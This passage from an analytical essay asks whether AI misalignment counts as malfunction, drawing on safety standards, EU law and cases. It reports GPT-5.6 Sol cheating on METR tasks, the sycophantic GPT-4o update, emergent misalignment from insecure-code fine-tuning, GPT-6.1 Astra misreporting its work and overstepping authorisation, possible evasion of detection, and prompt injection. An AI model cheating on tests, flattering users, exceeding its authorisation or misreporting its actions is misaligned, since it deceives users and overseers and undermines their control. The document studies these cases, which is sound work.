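But few people would say that the app was misaligned. It would be under the definition in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy institute CSIS, which counts a system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. CSIS includes mundane cases, such as a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid the traffic. By this definition, every malfunction on the intention account is also misalignment, so the word adds very little. *When is misalignment just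 a bug* holds instead that some failures are both bugs and misalignments, but that either can occur without the other. A medical system that misses a rare disease because its training never covered it, for example, has a bug but is not misaligned.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether better information would have solved the problem. The app had a sensible rule, to stop sending cars when the road was full, but a bad estimate of how full the road was. With a correct estimate, the same rule would have sent the cars another way. More information about the course would not have led the agent in CoastRunners to finish the race, because looping scored more points.

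A 2026 case involving Waymo's driverless cars looks a little like CoastRunners. According to an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Safety Concerns in Atlanta Neighborhood* (2026), a routing glitch made the cars circle the same residential streets repeatedly, and there were near-misses with pets. The summary calls this a malfunction. Training had rewarded the boat for circling, but nothing in the summary suggests the same of the cars.

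The same test gives a less clear result for the airline's assistant. Perhaps it would have told the passenger the real refund rule if the airline had included the rule in its instructions. Missing information would then partly explain the reply, as it did for the app, though the assistant could also have said that it did not know. If the instructions did include the rule and the assistant still promised her the whole fare, missing information would not explain the reply.

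## How do engineers, lawmakers and official reports draw the line?

People who write safety standards and laws have to classify failures even though philosophers haven't agreed on what a function is. They rarely argue for their choices, but each classification fits some accounts of function better than others.

Car engineers have the most developed scheme for drawing this line. A driverless car may hit a cyclist because its camera failed, or because the camera worked but the software mistook the cyclist for a signpost. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate safety standard for each kind of problem. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing has failed but the car's intended functions are not good enough for the situation. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous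 Vehicles* (2026) calls this "correct but inadequate function".

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts the problems of cameras, radar and similar sensors roughly as follows:

| Source of the problem | Example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An amplifier in the radar weakens | Mainly ISO 26262 |
| Software | The sensor's built-in program crashes | Mainly ISO 26262 |
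| Calibration | The sensor's settings drift with age | Mainly ISO 26262, but sometimes ISO 21448 |
| Environment | Dirt covers the radar | ISO 21448 |
| Combination | A cracked lens lets moisture condense inside | Both |

Whether poor performance counts as a malfunction depends on its root cause. A radar with a dirty cover and one with a weak amplifier may give equally bad readings, but only the one with the weak amplifier is malfunctioning.

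### When a trained network misses a cyclist

If a trained network mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, the error normally falls under ISO 21448. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that this standard covers hazards from a car's perception and decision-making modules, and separates these "functional insufficiencies" from faults because they need different measures. A mechanic can replace a dead camera, but a network that misses cyclists in low sun may need new training examples or a rule that stops the car from driving itself at sunset. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes work on traffic signs in which researchers detect a network's errors by examining its insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them.

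That is a good reason for having two standards, but it concerns repairs, not what the network is for. On the intention account, the missed cyclist looks like a malfunction, because the designers wanted the network to detect cyclists, detecting this one was physically possible, and the car was on an ordinary road. "Correct" must therefore mean something narrower here, such as that the network does as well as its specification requires. A network that is required to detect 999 cyclists in 1,000 can meet its specification and still miss one.

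The line between the standards also differs from the one that Floridi and colleagues draw. They argue that a copy of a program can't malfunction, because a design error is in every copy. ISO 26262 covers programming errors as well as worn-out parts, so engineers who follow it can say that a car is malfunctioning even if every car of that model has the same bug. A trained network's blind spot is also in every copy, but these engineers don't classify it as a malfunction.

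Suppose a driving system learns from recordings of human drivers and picks up their habit of rolling through stop signs. No part has failed and the code has no bug, so the system is not malfunctioning under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 covers the hazard. The answer is less clear if someone mislabelled stop signs in the recordings, since that resembles a programming error. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* cites a survey by Salay and Czarnecki of the gaps that appear when engineers apply ISO 26262 to machine-learned components.

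Engineers who looked only for malfunctions would miss some dangerous components. Under ISO 26262, a component needs only ordinary quality management if its failure would pose little risk. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module in this category may still create a hazard by misidentifying objects on the road, even when all the hardware works.

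Newer documents make the classification less important. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers inadequate outputs from AI components together with systematic errors and hardware errors. The UL 4600 standard concerns the overall safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Anyone making that argument has to account for the missed cyclist, whatever caused the mistake.

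### What the provider wrote down

The EU AI Act takes a position close to the intention account. *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

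Unlike Baker, the lawmakers count only intentions that the provider has put on record. If the airline secretly hopes that its assistant will talk passengers out of claiming refunds, but advertises it as a guide to their rights, its intended purpose is to guide passengers. Regulators therefore don't have to work out what the staff really wanted. But a provider can also narrow the purpose by careful drafting, for example by declaring that a chatbot is for entertainment only. The Act partly makes up for this with the category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that can be expected of people. The student who asks the airline's assistant about chemistry is probably an example, though homework help isn't misuse in the ordinary sense.

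The Act defines a safety component partly as one that fulfils a safety function. A 2026 amendment explicitly links that function to purpose by adding that a component fulfils it if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component can also qualify because its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people, whatever its purpose. Article 3 does not define failure or malfunctioning.

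The same article defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes at least one of these harms, even if only indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Because the definition covers an "incident" as well as a "malfunctioning", a company could not keep a death out of this category just by showing that its system had worked as designed. Harm caused by a misaligned model with no bug would count if it were serious enough, and nobody would have to decide whether the model had malfunctioned. The invented refund rule would almost certainly not count, because a hotel bill is not serious harm to property.

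The duty to report serious incidents applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that control access to essential services. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) noted that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

The Act also requires a fresh assessment when an unplanned change to a high-risk system affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose, and it treats the changed system as legally new. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, its provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness rules.

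Under Ferrario's own, stricter test, a system stays the same only while it remains equally trustworthy. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to complain that a system had become less reliable, because the less reliable system would be a different one. Davies's objection about hearts that cannot pump raised the same problem. Under the Act, only a change to the system itself makes it a new one, so the problem does not arise. If the hospital's system had started making mistakes only because the patients were different, it would still be the system its provider had assessed.

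Ferrario also warns that equating function with intended purpose requires care for systems that use generative methods, such as language models. A provider's statement that a chatbot is for "answering questions" records an intention but does little to determine which answers are failures.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

European law on compensation starts from the public's expectations instead. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the Product Liability Directive, a product, which can be software, is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to its explanatory recitals, courts should consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not a particular buyer, and should judge the product by its lack of safety, not its fitness for use. So a toaster that never gets warm is not defective in this sense, but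 one that toasts perfectly and gives people electric shocks is. A smoke alarm is different because its purpose is to prevent harm, so a court should take into account its failure to go off.

This test is closest to Scheele's version of the use account, on which proper use depends on people's rights and obligations. The intended purpose is only one consideration, alongside foreseeable use. Under the recitals, a warning cannot make a defective product safe, so the notice under a chatbot's replies would not be a complete defence.

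A malfunction is evidence of a defect. Normally the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in reasonably foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances, the court presumes that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, which is obviously faulty without any theory of function.

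A misaligned model's faults are rarely so obvious, since false medical advice can be as fluent as good advice. Another presumption in European Union law may help injured people more. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the injured person only has to show that a defect is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of such complexity, and add that the injured person doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty.

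Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to go on learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. So a company would not escape liability by saying that it never intended the behaviour, or that the system did only what it had learned to do. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect arose from software still under the manufacturer's control.

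A misaligned model without bugs can therefore be defective if it is unsafe. An assistant that praises a user's plan to stop taking her medicine might be an example if she became ill as a result. The software that produced the answer is a product, though the company might argue that the false answer itself is only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. The delighted passenger has a weaker claim because her hotel bill is a purely economic loss, and the Directive does not impose liability for such a loss alone.

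Under the Directive, a fault that nobody could have found is still a defect, as seemed right for large programs, but its maker may not have to pay for it. Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may withhold this defence. A product also does not become defective just because a better one appears. This is more lenient than the earlier suggestion about car exhaust, that a clean rival can turn an unwelcome effect into a misfunction.

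These rules apply to products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older products. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. An AI system first sold before the cutoff may still come under the new rules if continuous learning has substantially modified it, because the recitals treat such a product as newly supplied.

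### A bad copy or a bad design

Courts in the United States generally distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a ladder with a missing bolt. The maker is liable even if the factory took every reasonable care. A ladder has a design defect if it came out exactly as planned and the plan itself was unreasonably dangerous. In many states, the injured person has to show that the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. Some states ask instead, or as well, what safety an ordinary consumer would expect. (A product can also be defective because its maker failed to give adequate warnings.)

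A court tests for a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with the maker's own plan, which is also the standard on the intention account. For a design defect, the court is judging the plan itself, so the standard has to come from elsewhere. Requiring a reasonable alternative design is much like asking whether a side effect was avoidable, as Floridi and colleagues do with ovens.

A misaligned model seems to have a design defect, if it has a defect at all, because every copy behaves the same way. But a lawyer could argue that the design is the document in which the laboratory described how the model should behave, and that training is the manufacturing process. A model that flatters users would then depart from its intended design, like the ladder with the missing bolt. This argument would help the injured person in court, who would not have to show that a better way of training was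 available.

The argument is clever but probably weak. The laboratory chose the data and the rewards, tested the resulting weights, and deliberately copied them. The training recipe is therefore part of the plan for the product, and the description of good behaviour looks more like a list of goals. The argument is stronger if something went wrong during training, for instance if a technician loaded the wrong set of ratings.

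### Loss of control as a malfunction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction. Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, misalignment makes loss of control more likely, and a system is misaligned if its goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". These definitions don't require a bug, so a misaligned model that ran exactly as its code specified could cause a malfunction in the report's sense.

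This is closest to the intention account, but it covers more than Baker's version allows. Society doesn't design or sell the model, so it is unclear how society's intentions could give the model a function. A gambling app that does what its makers and customers want isn't broken, even if it goes against what most people in a country want.

The report's category excludes cases in which people lose control by relying too heavily on AI for important decisions. The report covers some of these under systemic risks, as risks to human autonomy. The exclusion fits ordinary usage, since a calculator has not malfunctioned when its owner forgets how to do long division. The category fits less well if somebody deliberately builds a system to escape human control and releases it. Nobody would control the system, but it would be working as its maker intended, so the case belongs more naturally under malicious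 use.

Another mixed case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page follows them instead of its user's. The report mentions this in its discussion of reliability, as a failure caused by someone else. On Baker's definition it can also be a malfunction, because a competent user asked the agent to do its job and it followed the attacker's instructions instead.

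The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The European Commission aims to align reporting under the AI Act with the OECD's approach wherever possible, and the two lists of harms are similar.

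The definition doesn't depend on any particular account of function, because harm from the ordinary use of a system is enough. It would cover a misaligned model without bugs that caused one of the harms, as well as an obedient model that a criminal used for fraud. So when the OECD attributes deleted emails to the "use and malfunction" of chatbots and agents, the phrase may only follow the wording of the definition, which makes it weak evidence that anyone had established that the chatbots were broken.

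## Which observed cases of misalignment count as malfunctions?

To show that an AI system malfunctioned, and wasn't just harmful or annoying, we need to know what it did, how often, and what its makers wanted. For most reported incidents, we know only what the system did. A few cases have fuller records, and the oldest comes from a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple arcade game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always beside the wall at the far right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the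 level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, which Fourie describes. To find out which wrong goal the agent had learned, the researchers let it walk through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it seems to have learned to go right rather than to go to the wall. A second network in the same system estimated how promising each situation was. Its estimates were highest at the wall, whether or not the coin was there, so the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

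Unlike in CoastRunners, the reward in CoinRun was for the right thing, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that an agent can learn an unintended goal even then. The paper excludes cases in which a model "breaks" or "acts randomly" from goal misgeneralization. In one of its examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner and kept losing points. Most people would call only the stuck agent broken, though the agent that followed the wrong partner did worse.

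On the intention account, the CoinRun agent malfunctioned if its makers intended it to collect coins wherever they were. But they fixed the coin's position to demonstrate this kind of failure, so in that sense the agent did what they wanted, like a car that crumples in a crash test. They call the reward the "intended objective", but that is a technical term for what the training rewards, not their reason for running the experiment. The use account gives a similar result, because nobody relies on the agent to fetch coins, and it serves very well as an illustration, which is its only real use.

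The reproduction account's implications are less clear. Going right and getting the coin always went together in training, but only the coin produced the reward, so an agent that went right in a level without a coin would have received nothing. As with the frog and its flies, getting the coin is therefore the better candidate for the agent's trained function, and the agent failed at it. But the levels where it failed were unlike any it was trained on, so the failure may not be a malfunction, just as a frog that snaps at lead pellets in a laboratory isn't defective.

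Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several separate training runs, so no single copy of the agent was at fault. If there was an error, it was in the choice of training levels, and it was easy to avoid. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of those levels greatly improved the results.

Later work suggests that a better agent is possible even without such levels. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, hardly better than the 55.50% for a simple program that always moved right. Their own agent explored some of the new levels without any reward and formed two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for. A person chose between them, and after further practice the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary and still missed more than a quarter of the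 coins, so it falls short of a solution, although the paper's full title describes it as one. Research on the problem continued with *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, Sol got hold of the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

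| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the model is being judged on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Solving the task within its rules |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Solving the task, on the occasions when it did not cheat |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Getting a result that passes |

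METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The way cheating is counted also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The last figure is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks.

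Choosing one of these figures means choosing a function for the model. If you send someone up a mountain and she takes the cable car, she has succeeded if you wanted a parcel delivered to the café at the top, but not if you wanted to test her fitness for an expedition. Quoting 270 hours treats Sol as a device for getting accepted results, while quoting 11.3 hours treats it as a device for doing the work. Discarding the cheating attempts isn't neutral either, because it treats something the model did as a measurement failure, like a broken stopwatch. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

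Sol's abilities don't depend on what it is for. But being able to write a difficult program is different from being able to get a submission accepted, and METR has to decide which of these abilities its test is meant to measure before it can say that a run succeeded.

On the intention account, cheating was a malfunction if OpenAI wanted Sol to follow the rules of its tasks, which it probably did. OpenAI's staff monitored the company's own use of the model, found cases of misconduct and reported them to METR, as a manufacturer might report faults. An honest failure at a 200-hour task would instead be a limit of ability, and Sol could have handed in an incomplete program and said it was unfinished.

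Sol's cheating is also a malfunction under the social version of the use account, because people who ask for software are entitled to expect software that works, and passing a test is only a sign that it does. It may not be a malfunction under the reproduction account, but we would need to know what Sol's training rewarded. If training rewarded passing tests by any means, then a successful cheat fulfilled Sol's trained function.

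Sol's cheating wasn't caused by a faulty copy either, though METR thinks the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so two products built on Sol might cheat at different rates. Like the invented refund rule, the cheating replaced the work the system was supposed to do, so Floridi and colleagues would have to call it a design error.

### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear within two days, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

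OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had meant to make ChatGPT's personality "more intuitive and effective" but had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account of how this might have happened. In reinforcement learning, several signals rate each answer, and their relative weights shape the model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

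Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose there are only two signals, and the weight of the main one is w:

total score = w × main signal + (1 − w) × thumbs signal

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight w of 0.8 and the thumbs signal has the rest, the frank answer has the higher combined score, 0.70 to 0.66. If w falls to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.60. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI uses more than two signals.) Nobody has decided to reward flattery, and the main signal still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin.

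The update was plainly a malfunction on the intention account, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, who found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second explanation of the update to a report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

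OpenAI had some warning, which complicates this verdict. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it had liked it. The company may therefore have wanted a model that people liked. But it withdrew the update within days and said that releasing it was the wrong call, which suggests that pleasing users was not its whole aim, although public criticism may also have played a part.

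On the use account, the answer depends on what people are entitled to expect from ChatGPT. OpenAI said that more people were using it for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that the company had not made this use a primary focus. This resembles the nurses' use of a chatbot to check prescriptions, which the makers didn't plan. OpenAI also accepted responsibility for treating the use with care, so somebody is now answerable for it, as Scheele requires. By that standard, ChatGPT fails when it encourages a person to act on impulse, even if she gives the answer a thumbs-up.

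The reproduction account suggests that the flattery was not a malfunction. OpenAI described its training as making higher-rated answers more likely, and flattering answers apparently had higher ratings. The update's training therefore selected for flattery, among other things, and the model did it well. The evidence about training comes from OpenAI itself, whereas with Sol we have to guess.

This is also the clearest example of type misfunction. Every copy of the update flattered people, and a comparable model that flattered them less certainly existed, because OpenAI restored it.

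### Harmful answers from insecure code

The next case is an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, whose paper *Nature* published in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. In each of the roughly 6,000 examples, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. They call this emergent misalignment.

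On a small set of selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the most strongly affected model. These rates don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose the questions. The control conditions are more informative. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. So the effect depended on training the model to supply insecure code to users who had not asked for it and didn't know it was insecure.

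On the intention account, the insecure code was not a malfunction, because the researchers trained the model to write it. They did not intend the hostile answers, but those answers violated no intended function, because the researchers made the model only to study it, not to give good advice. Suppose instead that a company fine-tuned a model on its own old code, without noticing that the code was full of security flaws, and sold the result as a programming assistant. If that assistant told a customer that humans should be enslaved, it would be malfunctioning on both the intention account and the use account.

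The reproduction account is hard to apply because we can describe what the training favoured in two ways. If it favoured writing insecure code, the hostile answers are a side effect, like a fan's noise. They are also failures by the standard of the model's earlier training, which had favoured harmless answers. But if the training favoured giving unsuspecting people something that harms them, the model is doing what it learned to do when it gives dangerous advice. The control conditions somewhat support the second description because they show that the user's ignorance affected what the model learned, though they don't show that the training selected for harming people.

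If the model's job is to write code, its hostile answers look like a type misfunction, because they are a side effect of how it was made, and the model fine-tuned on secure code writes code without them. But the two models write different kinds of code. It is less clear that anyone could train a model that inserts security holes without telling its users but otherwise behaves well.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

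In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

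After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in public use, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Rai gives no such rate for GPT-6.1 Astra, so we can't tell how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra. The 0% may not be reassuring either, because METR had warned in June that if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, they might have learned to evade detection.

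On the intention account, the decision is fairly similar to a factory's rejection of a faulty prototype. OpenAI intended the model to stay within its authorisation and report its work accurately, so the model was malfunctioning whenever it failed to do so in a test.

But a company can also reject a prototype that has nothing wrong with it. A carmaker might drop a working engine because it uses slightly more petrol than the company wants. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests this sort of decision, about how much overstepping is too much. So on the intention account, each overstep can be a malfunction even if OpenAI didn't reject the model for not working.

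A rejected prototype also usually does too little, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The article describes Jain as saying that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This difficulty matters for whether the model misfunctioned as a type. If a model can't persist with hard tasks without overstepping, then its overstepping is an unavoidable by-product, like a car's exhaust. If OpenAI could have trained an equally persistent model that asked permission, the overstepping was avoidable. OpenAI evidently hoped it was, since it planned to find out what had caused the "regression", an engineering term for something that gets worse in a newer version.

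The use account is harder to apply because the public never used this model. But we could judge it as an AI agent, just as we would call a leaking prototype kettle a bad kettle. People who give tasks to AI agents already expect them not to use services without permission, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet that expectation.

We don't know what the prototype's training rewarded. If OpenAI trained it to stop giving up early, and it sometimes earned the reward by overstepping, then overstepping may have been part of its trained function. But OpenAI's decision to reject the prototype was also a kind of selection. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the release of GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. If OpenAI released Astra partly because it stayed within scope, then staying within scope is one of the effects that explain why people now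 have it. On the reproduction account, rejecting a prototype can therefore help give its successor a function that the prototype never had.

### Comparing the verdicts

| Case | Intention account | Use account | Reproduction account | Type and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Malfunction if it was for collecting coins, but not as a demonstration | No malfunction, as nobody relies on it for coins | Probably failed at its trained function, in unfamiliar conditions | Design error in the training levels |
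| GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating | Malfunction | Malfunction, by what people expect of software | No malfunction if training rewarded passing by any means | Design error |
| GPT-4o update | Malfunction | Probably a malfunction | No malfunction, as training favoured agreeable answers | Type misfunction |
| Model fine-tuned on insecure code | No malfunction in the experiment, but it would be one in a product | Same as the intention account | Depends on how we describe what training favoured | Probably a type misfunction |
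| GPT-6.1 Astra | Malfunction in each overstep | Probably a malfunction, judged as an AI agent | Unknown, because we don't know what training rewarded | Type misfunction if the overstepping was avoidable |

The most stable verdict is that no individual copy was defective, since in all five cases the behaviour came from weights that every copy shares. The verdicts on Sol, the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra are also fairly stable, because what the company wanted largely coincided with what the public could expect. Only the reproduction account might imply that these three models did not malfunction, and we know enough about the training to confirm this only for GPT-4o.

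It is much less clear whether the CoinRun agent and the model fine-tuned on insecure code malfunctioned, because both were made for study. The answer depends on whether we judge them as research specimens or as the products they resemble. As specimens they succeeded. They are better cited as evidence that a product could malfunction in the same way if its makers unintentionally trained it like this than as examples of machines that broke.

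## What if designers, operators and users want different things from one system?

OpenAI's three models had fairly clearly malfunctioned, but malfunction is harder to judge when a system's makers and users want different things. Floridi and colleagues trace the whole issue of malfunction to gaps between an artifact's function, as its designer intended it, and its purpose, as its user experiences it.

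Many complaints about AI systems arise because designers, operators and users want different things from them. This can't explain every malfunction, since a kettle that won't heat disappoints its designer and its user alike. Floridi and colleagues judge malfunction against the specification and design, which in effect favors the designer. Artiga holds that designers, producers and users of paradigm artifacts all intend roughly the same use, but he allows that their intentions may differ in less central cases. An assistant that a laboratory trains, an airline deploys and passengers consult may well be one of those cases.

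### A working virus and a popular feed

Malware is an extreme case, because its author means to exploit its users. Suppose a woman downloads a free program that converts photographs to PDFs. It does this well, but it also copies her passwords and sends them to its author. She would say that something is badly wrong with the program, and its author would say that it works perfectly. If a coding error stopped it from sending the passwords, he would try to fix the bug, but she would be better off without knowing it.

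The user of a photo converter that steals passwords and the programmer who wrote it would disagree about which effect is the side effect. The user got the program to convert photographs, so for her the theft is an unwanted extra. Other converters steal nothing, so this one misfunctions as a type by the definition that Floridi and colleagues apply to ovens. For the programmer, stealing passwords is the function, and converting photographs is a way to get people to install the program.

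So it seems natural to say that the program functions properly for its author and malfunctions for her. But a program doesn't malfunction for everybody it harms. If the author had broken into her computer and secretly installed the program, she would never have used it for anything. It would then be as odd for her to complain that it was malfunctioning as to say that a burglar's crowbar malfunctioned because it opened your back door. (Her computer might be malfunctioning, since it is supposed to keep her passwords private.) The woman who downloaded the converter has a better complaint about the program itself, because its author offered it to her as a converter and she used it as one.

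A recommendation feed is a less sinister example. Suppose a company makes money from advertising and ranks posts by how long each is likely to hold people's attention, while many people open the feed to find out what is happening in their town. One morning the council posts that the bridge is open again, which holds the average reader for 5 seconds. Somebody else posts that the bridge is about to collapse, which holds the average reader for 40 seconds. The feed puts the rumour at the top, and a man who reads it drives ten miles out of his way to avoid the bridge. The feed did what the company built it to do, but it misled a man who wanted to know what was happening in his town.

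Unlike the malware author, the company didn't have to trick anybody, and it knew that people came to the feed for news. It may even depend on this, since they might not open the feed if they didn't hope to learn something. But it matters how the company presents the feed. If it advertises the feed as a way to keep up with local events, the man was using it as the company invited him to, and he can fairly say that it failed. If the company presents it purely as entertainment, he is more like the student who asks the airline's assistant about chemistry. Many feeds are probably somewhere in between.

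### How AI companies rank the parties

A company that sells one model to many businesses can't settle each conflict as it comes up, so it has to decide in advance whose wishes take priority. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to stay within them. Operators, whom OpenAI calls developers, direct their applications within those boundaries. Users direct the model's work within both OpenAI's and the operator's limits.

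How much operators and users can change depends on the rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Neither operators nor users can override a fairly small set of hard rules, most of them prohibitions, so the model should refuse a user who asks for help making a bomb. A larger set of rules are defaults that change on request. For instance, the model normally avoids abusing people, but it should generally agree if a user asks it to make fun of him.

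Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a default under which the model should approach questions objectively. Operators and users can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one just because it infers that the person would like to hear it.

An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) instructed the model to obey operators and users except when their instructions fell into specific categories that required refusal or a safer response. The new version puts more weight on what people mean. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. However, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy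 and in practice.

Anthropic ranks the parties in much the same order in its constitution for Claude, which it uses to guide its models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer and the user to a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Operators can give Claude a different name and personality, keep it to certain topics, or forbid a topic without explaining why, as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason. One of Anthropic's examples is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A new employee given this instruction would probably guess that the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays.

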